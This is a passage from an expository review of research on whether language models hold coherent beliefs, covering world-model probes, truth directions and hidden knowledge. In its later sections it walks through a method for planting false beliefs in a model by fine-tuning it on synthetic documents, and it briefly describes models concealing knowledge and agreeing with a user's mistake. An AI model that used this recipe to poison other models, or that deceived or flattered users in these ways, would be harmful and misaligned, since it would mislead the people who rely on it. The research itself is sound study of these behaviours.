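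Their own test was about related facts more than strict logic. For a set of everyday questions, they looked up connected facts in a database, such as the fact that books are used for school. They then tested whether a model's knowledge of the connected facts predicted whether it would answer the original question correctly. The predictions were poor even for models with 66 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), though larger models scored higher. Part of that improvement may come from the scoring method, average precision, which gives a higher score to any model that is right more often, even if the related answers predict nothing.

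Models also have trouble reversing facts. In 2023, Berglund and colleagues found that models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A", which they called the "reversal curse". Pretraining helps explain this. A sentence that names Oasis and then the Boardwalk club trains a model to predict the club from the band, but not the band from the club. Calderon and colleagues found that newer models still have this trouble, though reasoning often recovers the missing fact. In these cases the model has usually just failed to find the answer, which isn't a contradiction in its picture of the subject.

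Combining two facts can fail for a similar reason. Communications of the ACM's *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding* describes 2024 work by Mor Geva's group at Tel Aviv University on requests such as "find the mother of the singer of the hit song Superstition". The models could easily work out that the singer was Stevie Wonder, but when this took too many layers, too few remained for finding his mother, and the answer was wrong. Adding layers helped less than one might expect, because larger models still tended to use the first half of their layers to find a single fact.

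Writing out the steps avoids this problem. Once "Stevie Wonder" is in the text, the model can use all its layers to recall who his mother is. Models that reason before answering do this routinely, so old results on two-step questions are a poor guide to what they can do. However, reasoning helps only if the model brings up both facts. Answering a question about the singer's mother obviously requires identifying the singer, but it isn't obvious that explaining why summer is warm calls for checking when the Earth is closest to the Sun. The model could therefore keep giving a false explanation even though it has also learned the fact that refutes it.

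### A model trained on orbits

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which let him predict their positions accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a force that also explained much else. Both approaches predict orbits well, so accurate predictions can't show which one a model has learned. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, therefore looked at how a model generalises when it learns something new from a few examples. They call this an inductive bias probe, because a learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data in one way rather than another.

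The board game Othello is the easiest case to follow. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, and the rest of the game depends only on the board. The probe has five steps:

1. Train a model on records of games until it predicts legal moves well.
2. Invent a task in which the right answer depends only on the board, by giving each board a label of 0 or 1 at random.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 examples of this task.
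4. Have the copy label other game records.
5. Repeat this with 100 invented tasks, using a fresh copy each time, and compare the labels.

If the model represents games by their boards, its copies should give the same label to two records that end in the same board. They should also often give different labels to records that end in different boards. Write m(x) for a copy's label for record x, and s(x) for the board that x leads to. The two scores are then

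respecting the board = Pr[m(x) = m(y) | s(x) = s(y)]

distinguishing boards = 1 − Pr[m(x) = m(y) | s(x) ≠ s(y)],

which Vafa and colleagues rescale so that 0 means an uninformative model and 1 a perfect one. Both scores are necessary, because a model that gave every record the same label would do perfectly on the first.

One of several kinds of network tested was a transformer, the design behind most language models. Its top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time, but it scored only 0.70 for respecting the board and 0.62 for distinguishing boards. It was especially likely to confuse boards that allowed the same next moves. It seems to have learned enough about the board to choose a legal move, but not to have organised everything it learned around the board.

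Yet the same transformer could use what it had learned. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which player had more pieces, it was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had never been trained on games. The probe may therefore understate the transformer's knowledge of the board.

To study orbits, Vafa and colleagues trained a 109-million-parameter transformer on 10 million simulated solar systems. The training data contained only the coordinates of planets and their suns at regular intervals. Because it included no text, the results show what a network can learn from predicting orbits, but not what ChatGPT or Claude has learned about gravity. The transformer predicted positions almost perfectly, accounting for more than 99.99% of the variation (R² > 0.9999).

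The model did badly on the probe. In Newtonian physics, the future of an orbit depends on the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. The model's fine-tuned copies often gave similar outputs for systems where these quantities were very different, and different outputs for systems where they were nearly the same.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the transformer to predict the force on a planet. They used symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to find the law behind its predictions. The true law is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between the planet and its sun. The search found a different formula in each of five samples of data, and none was close. Two of them were F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)) and F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five left out distance. The researchers also gave the true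 masses, positions and velocities to a simple prediction method, and the search found Newton's law from its predictions in all five samples.

The formulas are good evidence that the transformer didn't apply Newton's law, but poor evidence for the paper's conclusion that it behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. All five samples came from the same test set, and a single fine-tuned model made the predictions. If no simple formula fits those predictions overall, the search will return whichever one happens to suit each sample.

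Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three general language models, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions of a planet orbiting the Sun, along with the size of the force at 10 of them, and asked it to fill in the rest. They did this for five solar systems. The prompt called the forces only "outcomes". A physicist who suspected gravity could multiply each known number by the square of the planet's distance from the Sun, find that the result was always nearly the same, and use it to calculate the others. Most of the models' predictions were poor.

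Newton's law was certainly in these models' training data, so this looks like another failure to apply a learned principle. But the models also had to guess what the numbers meant and write out hundreds of calculated values, and could have failed at either. All three models are now old, and the test was too small to support a general conclusion.

### Changing the training or the test

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found that changes to the training could produce a Newtonian model. The original transformer received each coordinate as one of 7,000 separate tokens, and nothing in its input showed that neighbouring tokens stood for neighbouring places. They replaced the tokens with ordinary numbers and added some noise during training, so that small errors wouldn't build up. They also changed how many past positions the model could use. In Newton's physics, two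 are enough if the time between them is short:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)².

A model that receives only two positions therefore has to work out something like the acceleration, which depends on the force. The researchers could read the force from this model's activations almost perfectly (R² of about 0.999). When a model received 100 past positions, they could read the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly but the force less well. That model also predicted orbits more accurately.

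So a model that lacks Newton's physics may still have a coherent picture of orbits, in this case Kepler's. A test for Newton's physics alone would miss it, just as the interviews about force could miss a theory that the interviewers had not thought of. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their probe can only test for a picture that someone has specified in advance. But the new experiment was simpler than theirs, because every orbit had the same central mass and the model never had to learn how force depends on mass.

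Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, argue that the probe destroys what it is meant to measure. They repeated the orbit experiment and compared two ways of getting the force from the transformer. When they left the model unchanged and trained only a simple readout of its activations, the estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on systems unlike those in training. When they fine-tuned the whole model, as Vafa and colleagues had, the correlation was 0.05. Fine-tuning had weakened the model's representation of the planet's speed and distance from its star.

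They blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which every star had the same mass. This could explain the poor results on our solar system, which has only one star. It is a less convincing explanation for the strange force laws, because Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned that model on thousands of systems with stars of different masses.

Both sets of results may be right, because they measure different things. Internò and colleagues show that the transformer contained information about force, while Vafa and colleagues show that it didn't rely on that information when learning something new.

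### A bag of map pieces

In *Insofar As I Think LLMs “Don’t Really Understand Things”*, the AI researcher John Wentworth illustrates the fragment view with a bag of photographs, each showing a small piece of a world map that has been thrown away. He suggests that a person would put the pieces back together, while a language model would leave them separate. The model could connect three or four pieces to answer a question, but it would never notice that the pieces couldn't all fit on one map. His example is a mathematical proof in which a model defines a symbol one way and later uses it as if it meant something else.

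Wentworth says he is describing what he thinks with his "LLM skeptic hat" on, and he grants that larger models put together larger consistent pieces. The example of proofs is also out of date. Communications of the ACM describes AlphaProof, a Google system that writes proofs in a formal language and tries again whenever a computer checker rejects one. The checker would reject a proof in which a symbol changed its meaning, and models now write long proofs that it accepts.

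Several readers replied that people don't fit everything they know about a subject together either. One described a video game player who said to build something "as soon as possible" and then posted a list of priorities with that item near the bottom. The studies of human learners support this objection. If people's knowledge is also fragmented, the difference between them and models is in how large the fragments are and how often someone compares them.

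The best evidence against the view that models hold only fragments of knowledge comes from experiments that find something like a map inside a model. According to Communications of the ACM, Charles Jin at MIT trained a language model on programs that control a simulated robot. By late in training, it wrote correct programs for more than 90% of requests, and a probe could extract the robot's position and direction from its activations. The probe might have been computing these from the program, so Jin changed the meanings of the commands. If the probe had been doing the computation, it should have adapted. It didn't, which suggests that the model was keeping track of the robot.

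Other models have learned maps that contain mistakes. Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on taxi journeys in New York, and it produced usable routes through Manhattan. But the street map they reconstructed from it included flyovers and direct connections that don't exist, and the model suggested impossible routes when they introduced closures and diversions. This result fits a mixture of the two views, since the model's knowledge was coherent enough for ordinary journeys but not for unusual ones.

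A model can also have a good map and fail to add to it. In *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, Park (2026) trained a small transformer on seven kinds of geometry question about 5,075 real cities, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The model saw only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates, but a world map still appeared in its activations.

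Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on questions about them. Training on questions about angles also improved the model's answers to the other kinds of question about Atlantis, but training on questions about distances taught it to answer distance questions and little else. When Park combined distance questions with another kind, many of the new cities ended up off the map, and the errors in their positions were nearly ten times as large as when Park left distances out. A model that had Atlantis in its pretraining data placed those cities as accurately as any others, so their location didn't cause the errors.

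## Reading a model's beliefs from its internal activity

Park found a map of the world in a model's activations, and Jin found the position of a simulated robot. Researchers have also looked in activations for a difference between true and false statements. Suppose a model outputs the claim that summer is warm because the Earth is nearer the Sun. If there is such a difference, it might show whether the model represents that explanation as true, or represents the Earth's tilt as the real cause but outputs something else.

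### Building a truth probe

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, used a typical recipe. They collected 1,594 short statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", half true and half false, and ran each through a model. At a chosen layer, they recorded the activations for the last token, the full stop, because by then the model has processed the whole sentence. In Llama 3.1 8B, these activations are a list of 4,096 numbers. Call the list h. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

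p(true) = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

w is the list of weights and b is a constant, which Poulis and colleagues left out because they had first subtracted the average activations. Training on 70% of the statements adjusts the weights until the probabilities match the labels, and the other 30% serve as a test. The language model doesn't change. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, with true statements towards one end and false ones towards the other, so researchers call w a truth direction.

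Researchers usually score a probe by its AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, 1 is perfect, and 0 means the probe rates every false statement above every true one. A high score on new cities shows only that the probe works for sentences about cities, so researchers also test it on other topics.

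This line of work grew quickly in 2023, when Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained small neural networks to distinguish true statements from false ones using a model's activations. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark then found that a linear probe could also separate them, and that their truth directions, the directions in activation space that distinguish true from false statements, generalized across topics and sentence structures. A simple probe gives better evidence about the model because a more powerful classifier can compute more of the answer itself.

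### Finding truth without labels

Labels come from people, who may be wrong or may not know the answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them by using logic. Their method, contrast-consistent search, has four steps:

1. Answer each yes-or-no question both ways, for example "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No".
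2. Record the model's activations for both versions. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that a probe can't simply detect which word is there.
3. Use a probe to turn the two sets of activations into probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that the "Yes" and "No" versions are true.
4. Adjust the probe to make the following loss as small as possible, averaged over all the questions:

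loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term penalises outputs unless at least one probability is close to 0. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, whereas 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Burns and colleagues' method was right 71.2% of the time, averaged over five models and ten sets of questions. The models' own answers were right 67.2% of the time, after correcting for their tendency to favour one answer, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. The method's loss doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Burns and colleagues counted whichever choice gave the higher accuracy.

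They also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to see whether the models would copy the mistakes. Most models didn't, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of the probe on its activations stayed at about 83%. This would be expected if the model still represented the truth while giving false answers, but the result comes from a single model.

Logical consistency isn't enough to identify truth, however, because other properties also apply to a statement or its negation but rarely to both. Two examples are "most people would say this" and "the speaker in this text would say this", and a probe that tracked either could have a very low loss. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes a related objection, that the most noticeable difference left between the paired statements need not be knowledge. Labeling the training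 statements as true or false solves this only if they include popular falsehoods. Few people are wrong about which country Paris is in, so a probe trained on statements about cities could learn to detect what people commonly say. It would then rate as true the claim that summer happens because Earth is closer to the sun, even in a model that represented the claim as false.

### Right answers behind wrong ones

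Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, asked whether models that answer wrongly still represent the right answer. They trained probes to predict whether a model's own answer was correct, using two versions each of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes worked best on the answer tokens, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for one Mistral model had an AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best measure based on the model's output probabilities.

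They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little when the model was usually right. But it raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points on some groups of questions where the model usually gave the same wrong answer, switched between a right and a wrong one, or gave many different answers. The probe can choose a right answer only if the model produced one, though, so we can't learn anything from this experiment about questions that the model got wrong every time.

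Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, got round this by adding the right answer to the list when the model never produced it. They asked Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, and sampled 1,000 answers to each. They measured knowledge of a question as

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores above the wrong one) / (all pairs of a right and a wrong answer).

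The score for each answer can be external, such as the probability of generating it or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct, or internal, from a linear probe. For example, one question for Gemma was which company produced the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. The list contained two right answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, which makes eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Gemma had a 76% chance of answering "BMW" and about a 1% chance of answering "Volvo", and its probabilities of generating each answer ranked the right answer higher in only three of the eight pairs. The probability of replying "True" did so in five pairs, and the probe did so in all eight.

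Averaged over the three models, the internal K was 40% higher than the best external K. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Part of the gap may exist because the probe was trained on about 2,000 other questions of the same four kinds, while the external scores had no such training. The probe could have learned what right answers to such questions tend to look like.

For 56% of the questions, all of the sampled answers were wrong. In 9% of questions, the probe rated the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had never produced it. In these cases the model holds knowledge that it does not express, much like the facts that Calderon and colleagues counted as encoded but not known. However, they are a minority of the questions that the models always got wrong.

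Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, also found hidden answers in a minority of errors. They studied eight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its middle layers to see which tokens score highest there. They counted a right answer as readable if its first token scored higher than those of up to eight other answers to questions of the same kind. The right answer was readable in 23–42% of the errors with the logit lens, 27–31% with a trained probe, and 10–15% with a control probe trained on random labels. The logit lens, the trained probe and a corrected version of the lens all agreed on only 10–16% of the errors. They warn against treating this measure as a belief.

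### Knowledge behind a badly placed threshold

A model's output probabilities may already contain much of the information a probe finds. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a tiny model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether each of 1,200 conclusions followed from a list of premises. Half did. The model always answered "yes", so its answers didn't distinguish valid conclusions from invalid ones, but a probe on its activations did so with an AUC of 0.96.

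However, the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" also distinguished valid conclusions from invalid ones, with an AUC of 0.89. Valid conclusions tended to get a stronger "yes", but "yes" scored higher than "no" for every conclusion. When Villuri and colleagues adjusted a single number to require a stronger "yes", the model's accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUC was only about 0.01 higher than that of the output scores.

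A badly placed threshold can't explain what Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of the answers to a single question, and raising or lowering all their scores by the same amount doesn't change that order. Another objection, from Villuri and colleagues, might apply. When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness at least as well as probes did, because the models often failed by writing fragments. This is less likely to matter for Gekhman and colleagues' questions, where nearly every answer is a short name.

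### When the activations agree with the wrong answer

If a probe doesn't find the right answer inside a model, the model may represent a false answer as true, or it may represent nothing useful about the question. Only the first would suggest a misconception. K could help distinguish these cases. It is near 1 when the model's activations favour the right answers, near 0 when they favour the wrong ones, and near 1/2 when they favour neither. But Gekhman and colleagues report averages over many questions, which don't show how many questions had a K near 0.

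Villuri and colleagues tested a tiny model whose internal activity held almost no information about the right answer. They described an ant's moves on a grid and asked where it ended up. When the path had four to six steps, the model's output scores had an AUC of 0.54 and the probe only 0.58. Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, tried to separate ignorance from concealment in eight models. When a model knew the answer, a probe picked out the right option 70–87% of the time, and its accuracy stayed high when the model was hiding what it knew. For questions the model couldn't answer, the probe was right 28–40% of the time, not far above the 25% expected by chance.

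Orgad and colleagues trained probes to predict, from a model's activations on a single answer, how it would behave over 30 samples. The probes were good at recognising questions that drew many different answers (AUC 0.84–0.90), but much worse at recognising those where the model kept giving the same wrong answer (0.59–0.67). This is what we would expect if models represent their steady errors much as they represent facts, although the probes may have missed a real difference.

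Models can represent falsehoods in this way. Slocum and colleagues found that planted false claims often resembled genuine knowledge when measured with a probe, unless they contradicted basic facts about the world. *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) checked for hidden doubt with a "Jacobian lens", which shows whether words such as "false" appear in the activations.

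A researcher could test whether a model holds the distance theory of the seasons by applying a truth probe to the false claims that follow from it. A model that holds the theory should represent all of them as true. Gekhman and colleagues deliberately left related facts out of their definition of knowledge, so a high or low K for one fact doesn't show whether that fact is part of a coherent set of beliefs.

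### One truth direction or several

A probe can be used this way only if the truth direction it learns from one kind of statement also works for others, and negation is a simple test. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann reported in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2024) that Azaria and Mitchell's classifiers failed on negated versions of the statements they had been trained on. Poulis and colleagues found that the result depends on the layer. In layers 4–10 of Llama 3.1 8B, a probe trained on plain statements about cities classified new ones almost perfectly but got negated ones backwards, with an AUC near 0. For example, it classified "The city of Paris is not in Australia" as false. A probe would do this if it detected only whether the city and the country belonged together. In the middle layers, a probe trained the same way worked for both kinds of statement.

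*Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) suggests that success with negation depends more on the language model than on the probe. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) provides some support by comparing Marks and Tegmark's probes with a classifier given only the words of each statement. After training on statements that one number was larger than another, the word classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong. The probe for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 got 7% right. The probe for the 70-billion-parameter version avoided the reversal but got only 55% right, little better than guessing.

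A probe may also respond to how ordinary a sentence sounds. *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* (2025) found that negation did not affect its probes, but they became less accurate as rewording made statements less like normal text. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth direction changed when they put "Is the following correct?" before the statement. For simple facts, the new direction was nearly perpendicular to the old one in some layers, although directions found with differently worded instructions were very similar to one another. A model evidently represents a sentence differently when it is prompted to judge whether the sentence is true.

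Harder statements need different directions too. A probe trained on claims about how many of two cities are in a country had an AUC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities. A probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82, so the model's internal activity did contain the information, but the first probe missed it. Orgad and colleagues found that probes transferred between tasks that needed similar skills, such as recalling facts, but rarely did better than the output probabilities alone when transferred between other tasks.

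Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that models have both general and local truth directions. They trained probes for Llama 3.3 70B on five kinds of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of them worked well on the others. But these probes were little better than guessing (AUC about 0.55) when the model changed its answer to agree with a user who claimed to be an expert. A probe trained on all the kinds of truth and lying together worked well on every one. After removing the shared directions from the activations, Ying and colleagues still found others that worked for one kind of statement and almost no other.

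The probes' failure on agreeable answers matters because a model that goes along with a user's mistake may not believe it. When GPT-4 told West's parent that the heavier toy truck would fly further, a probe trained on ordinary facts might well have failed to show whether the model was flattering the parent or was itself mistaken. Fine-tuning seems to make the problem worse. Probes trained on the other kinds of truth detected agreeable lies with an AUC of 0.74 in the 70-billion-parameter Llama that had only been pretrained, and 0.62 in the fine-tuned version.

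### Truth representations that change during a conversation

In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's representation of the truth stays the same during a conversation. They trained a probe for Gemma 3 27B on answers to basic science questions. Some training prompts said it was "opposite day" and asked for wrong answers, so the probe would have to track the facts and not just the expected reply. They then gave the model a ready-made conversation, as if it had taken part, in which a chatbot talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

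Afterwards, Gemma answered 95% of general questions correctly, down from 99%, but its accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 78% to 0%. The probe reading its activations still rated the true answers to general questions as more factual, but it now rated the false answers to questions about chakras as more factual.

The same happened with a conversation about whether the model was conscious, both when Lampinen and colleagues replayed an existing script and when they held a new conversation with Gemma. In a scripted argument between two chatbots, the representation switched back and forth depending on whose turn it was. A science-fiction story about people living inside the Sun had almost no effect. The changes were somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and hardly present in the 4-billion-parameter one, so stronger models may be more prone to them.

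Lampinen and colleagues think the model is playing a role. The rapid switching fits this well, since a real change of belief would be unlikely to reverse with every turn. The switching also means that a probe alone can't distinguish a misconception from imitation of a mistaken speaker. If a model's activations mark the distance explanation as true during a chat with a confused pupil, the probe may be picking up what the model's current character would believe. A researcher would need to repeat the reading in new conversations with different apparent speakers, just as for the model's stated answers. Contrast-consistent search was no more reliable than the probe, and usually did worse than chance on questions about the topic of a long conversation.

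### Do models use what a probe detects?

A probe may detect information that the model doesn't use to produce its answers. Researchers can test for this by changing the activations and seeing whether the answers change. Ying and colleagues pushed the activations of Llama 3.1 8B along various truth directions while it compared a right and a wrong answer to factual questions. Directions specific to one kind of statement raised the odds of the right answer by about 5% on average, but the general truth direction lowered them by about 7%. So the direction that best detects truth across all kinds of statement may be a blend of narrower directions that the model doesn't use as a whole. The changes also had hardly any effect when the model initially favoured the wrong answer, so they are weak evidence that it had hidden knowledge of the right answer when it made errors.

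Ruscio and Thompson got much larger effects by strengthening the right answer to each question in a model's final activations, to the level typical of its correct answers. The model then produced the right first token for 83–92% of the questions it had gotten wrong, while a random change of the same size almost never worked. But the full answer was right in only 31–38% of cases, and errors where the right answer could be read from the activations were no easier to fix than the rest. Because the researchers supplied the right answer, this shows that a small change can alter a model's choice of word, but not that the model knew the answer.

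They then used questions that a model had answered correctly in one format and wrongly in another. Copying activations from the successful attempt into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, produced the right first token in 56–89% of cases. Activations from a different question did so in at most 12%. The successful attempt's activations may already have contained the answer by that depth, so the copying may have only transferred it. Removing what a probe reads gives better evidence that models use it. When Ruscio and Thompson removed the direction that made a right answer readable in the middle layers, the answer's score relative to its rival fell far more than when they removed a random direction, although they say that some of the records behind this result still need checking.

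Lampinen and colleagues found that pushing activations in the same direction could change a model's answers one way early in a conversation and the opposite way later. These experiments scored each question separately, so they can't show whether correcting one representation would also correct the answers that depend on it. To study misconceptions, an experimenter would have to change how a model represents one claim, such as the cause of summer, and then ask the related questions about Australia and the Earth's orbit.

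## Planting a false belief and testing how deep it goes

Researchers can change what a model treats as true by training it on a falsehood. Because they know where the falsehood came from, they can compare the model before and after training and measure how far the claim has spread. When a model makes an ordinary error, nobody knows which texts it came from or what else those texts taught the model.

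Slocum and colleagues measure what they call belief depth. A planted belief is deep if the model uses it in related tasks, still asserts it under scrutiny and argument, and represents it like ordinary knowledge. They planted 24 claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, and grouped them by how strongly they conflicted with what the model already knew.

| Class of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
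| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | The Syrian government crushed the uprising of December 2024 |
| Events before the training data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

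The egregious class also includes the claim that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F (232°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (177°C).

For each claim, the researchers started from several paragraphs describing a world in which it was true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. A detailed description can settle in advance questions that the false claim alone leaves open, such as whether a year on Earth would still be the same length if gravity weakened with the cube of the distance instead of the square.

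### Three ways to plant a claim

The simplest method was prompting. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 20 system prompts (instructions that users don't normally see) for each claim, and the researchers used the one that convinced the model best.

Mechanistic editing changes a model's parameters where it seems to store a fact. The researchers broke each description into single-sentence facts and used AlphaEdit, which looks for the layer that holds the existing fact and alters it. After the edit, the activations for the subject, such as the best temperature for baking a cake, should lead to "450°F" instead of "350°F". To protect the model's other knowledge, AlphaEdit allows only changes that should barely affect how the model processes a large sample of Wikipedia.

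Synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model on many generated documents that all take the claim to be true:

1. A language model lists types of document, such as textbooks and news articles, proposes specific documents of each type and writes them. It then criticises and revises each one. This produces 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
2. The researchers put the same marker at the start of every document and don't train the model to predict it. They also add 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the model tends to bring up the claim in unrelated answers.
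3. They fine-tune the model to predict the next token in this mixture, much as in pretraining.

### Using a planted claim in other tasks

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the model used each claim in tasks that only indirectly involved it. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write software for a smart oven, answer questions about safety procedures in commercial bakeries, and roughly estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment, since hotter ovens should wear out sooner. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether each answer fitted the false version of the facts or the true one, and the researchers left out unclear answers.

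Both prompting and document fine-tuning usually led the model to use the claim, though less often in practical tasks when the claim was egregious. The gravity claim affected the model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. Mechanistic editing often planted one aspect of a claim without the rest. After fine-tuning on documents written only in English, the model gave the false answers as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean as in English, so the claim wasn't tied to English wording.

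Some of this spread may come from repeating the documents. One planted claim was that traders unconsciously favour prices related to the Fibonacci sequence. When asked whether finance students should take courses in psychology and neuroscience, the fine-tuned model recommended them. It cited a researcher's discovery and a hedge fund's 23% improvement in predictions, both invented in the original description. The model had connected the claim with a question about teaching, but it hadn't worked out anything new about traders. An answer about wear on bakery ovens would be better evidence, if none of the documents had discussed that wear.

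Fine-tuned models also mentioned the planted subject somewhat more often than the original model, even with the marker and the web pages. A model that brings up a claim too readily will seem to have connected the claim to more of its knowledge than it has.

### Challenging the model

To test how firmly the model held a claim, the researchers told it that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. They also had a second model argue against the claim for four rounds. Finally, they showed the model a text stating the claim, told it that a model with false beliefs had written the text, and asked what was wrong.

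| Test | Prompting | Mechanistic editing | Document fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related tasks, consequences and estimates | Usually used the claim | Rarely used it | Usually used the claim |
| Warning that it had learned something false | Often dropped the claim | Did poorly | Mostly kept the claim |
| Four rounds of argument | Often dropped the claim | Did poorly | Mostly kept the claim |
| Finding the error in a text | Often found it | Did poorly | Usually missed it, except for the least plausible claims |

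After document fine-tuning on the Kansas claim, for example, the model was asked for errors and made a muddled remark about when an abortion ban took effect. It then repeated that the amendment had passed, although voters had rejected it. With the same claim in its prompt and no fine-tuning, the model said the amendment had failed.

The cake claim also persisted with extra reasoning. The researchers planted it and five others in Qwen3-32B, which can reason before it answers, and told it to look for contradictions and question how reliable its knowledge was. Up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning made no consistent difference, and the model switched positions partway through in at most 10% of cases. In one answer about cakes, it noted that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. This can't be a failure of recall, because the model had produced the right temperature and rejected it.

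As described earlier, the model used the inverse cube law of gravity in calculations but rejected it when asked to criticise a text. The request for criticism strongly hinted that something in the text was wrong. But the same hint didn't help it reject most of the plausible claims, so the model must have kept enough of Newton's real law to recognise the error. The model resembles the adults who still answer more slowly when science contradicts a childhood intuition, except that the model's older idea is the correct one.

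The researchers classed both claims as egregious, so that label doesn't explain why the cake claim held up better. A likely reason is that little else depends on oven temperature, while much of what a model knows about planets conflicts with an inverse cube law. Under that law, a planet nudged off a circular orbit would spiral into the Sun or away from it. The cake claim may therefore seem deep partly because it is isolated. It may also have limits. In a harder test, the model saw full descriptions of the true and false versions side by side, and for egregious claims as a group it usually didn't choose the false one.

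Two further experiments tested whether the fine-tuned model was only role-playing. The first used scenarios in which a wrong answer would cause real harm. A model told to pretend often dropped the false claim, whereas the fine-tuned model kept it much more often, at least for subtle falsehoods and events within its training period. In the second, the researchers fine-tuned a model on conversations that began by calling the claim false and telling the model to pretend it was true. Without that instruction, the model stopped giving the false answers. Training a model to pretend evidently doesn't plant a belief, so the results of ordinary document fine-tuning are probably not just role-play.

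Presenting evidence was more effective than arguing. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, the fine-tuned model gave far fewer false answers. But a simulated search that returned the false account had a comparable effect in the opposite direction on the original model, which had never believed the claim. This test therefore mostly measures how strongly models follow authoritative text in their context.

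### Probing planted beliefs

Truth probes often fail to distinguish planted claims from genuine knowledge. Slocum and colleagues found this even for claims planted by prompting alone, and the probes usually classified the true versions of those claims as false. Since models often abandoned the prompted beliefs when challenged, passing this test is weak evidence that a belief is deep.

In a harder test, the researchers planted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had left alone. They trained a probe to separate true from false statements on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. The probe detected most of the planted falsehoods, but it missed all those about events after the training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. No single direction that worked for other subjects distinguished the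 missed falsehoods from ordinary knowledge.

Detecting a falsehood this way doesn't show that the model disbelieves it. The generated documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probe seems to have responded to how normal a statement sounds. The probe also seems to have responded to planted falsehoods somewhat as it did to hypothetical scenarios, which is closer to doubt.

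### What makes a planted belief deep

The researchers started with poor documents that contradicted the description, supported the claim only vaguely and contained gaps such as "[Name Here]", then had Claude improve one feature at a time. Making the documents consistent or having them support the claim more directly increased belief substantially. Making them more realistic or attributing them to well-known people and institutions had much less effect. Even a notice at the top saying that the document was false reduced belief only in the egregious claims.

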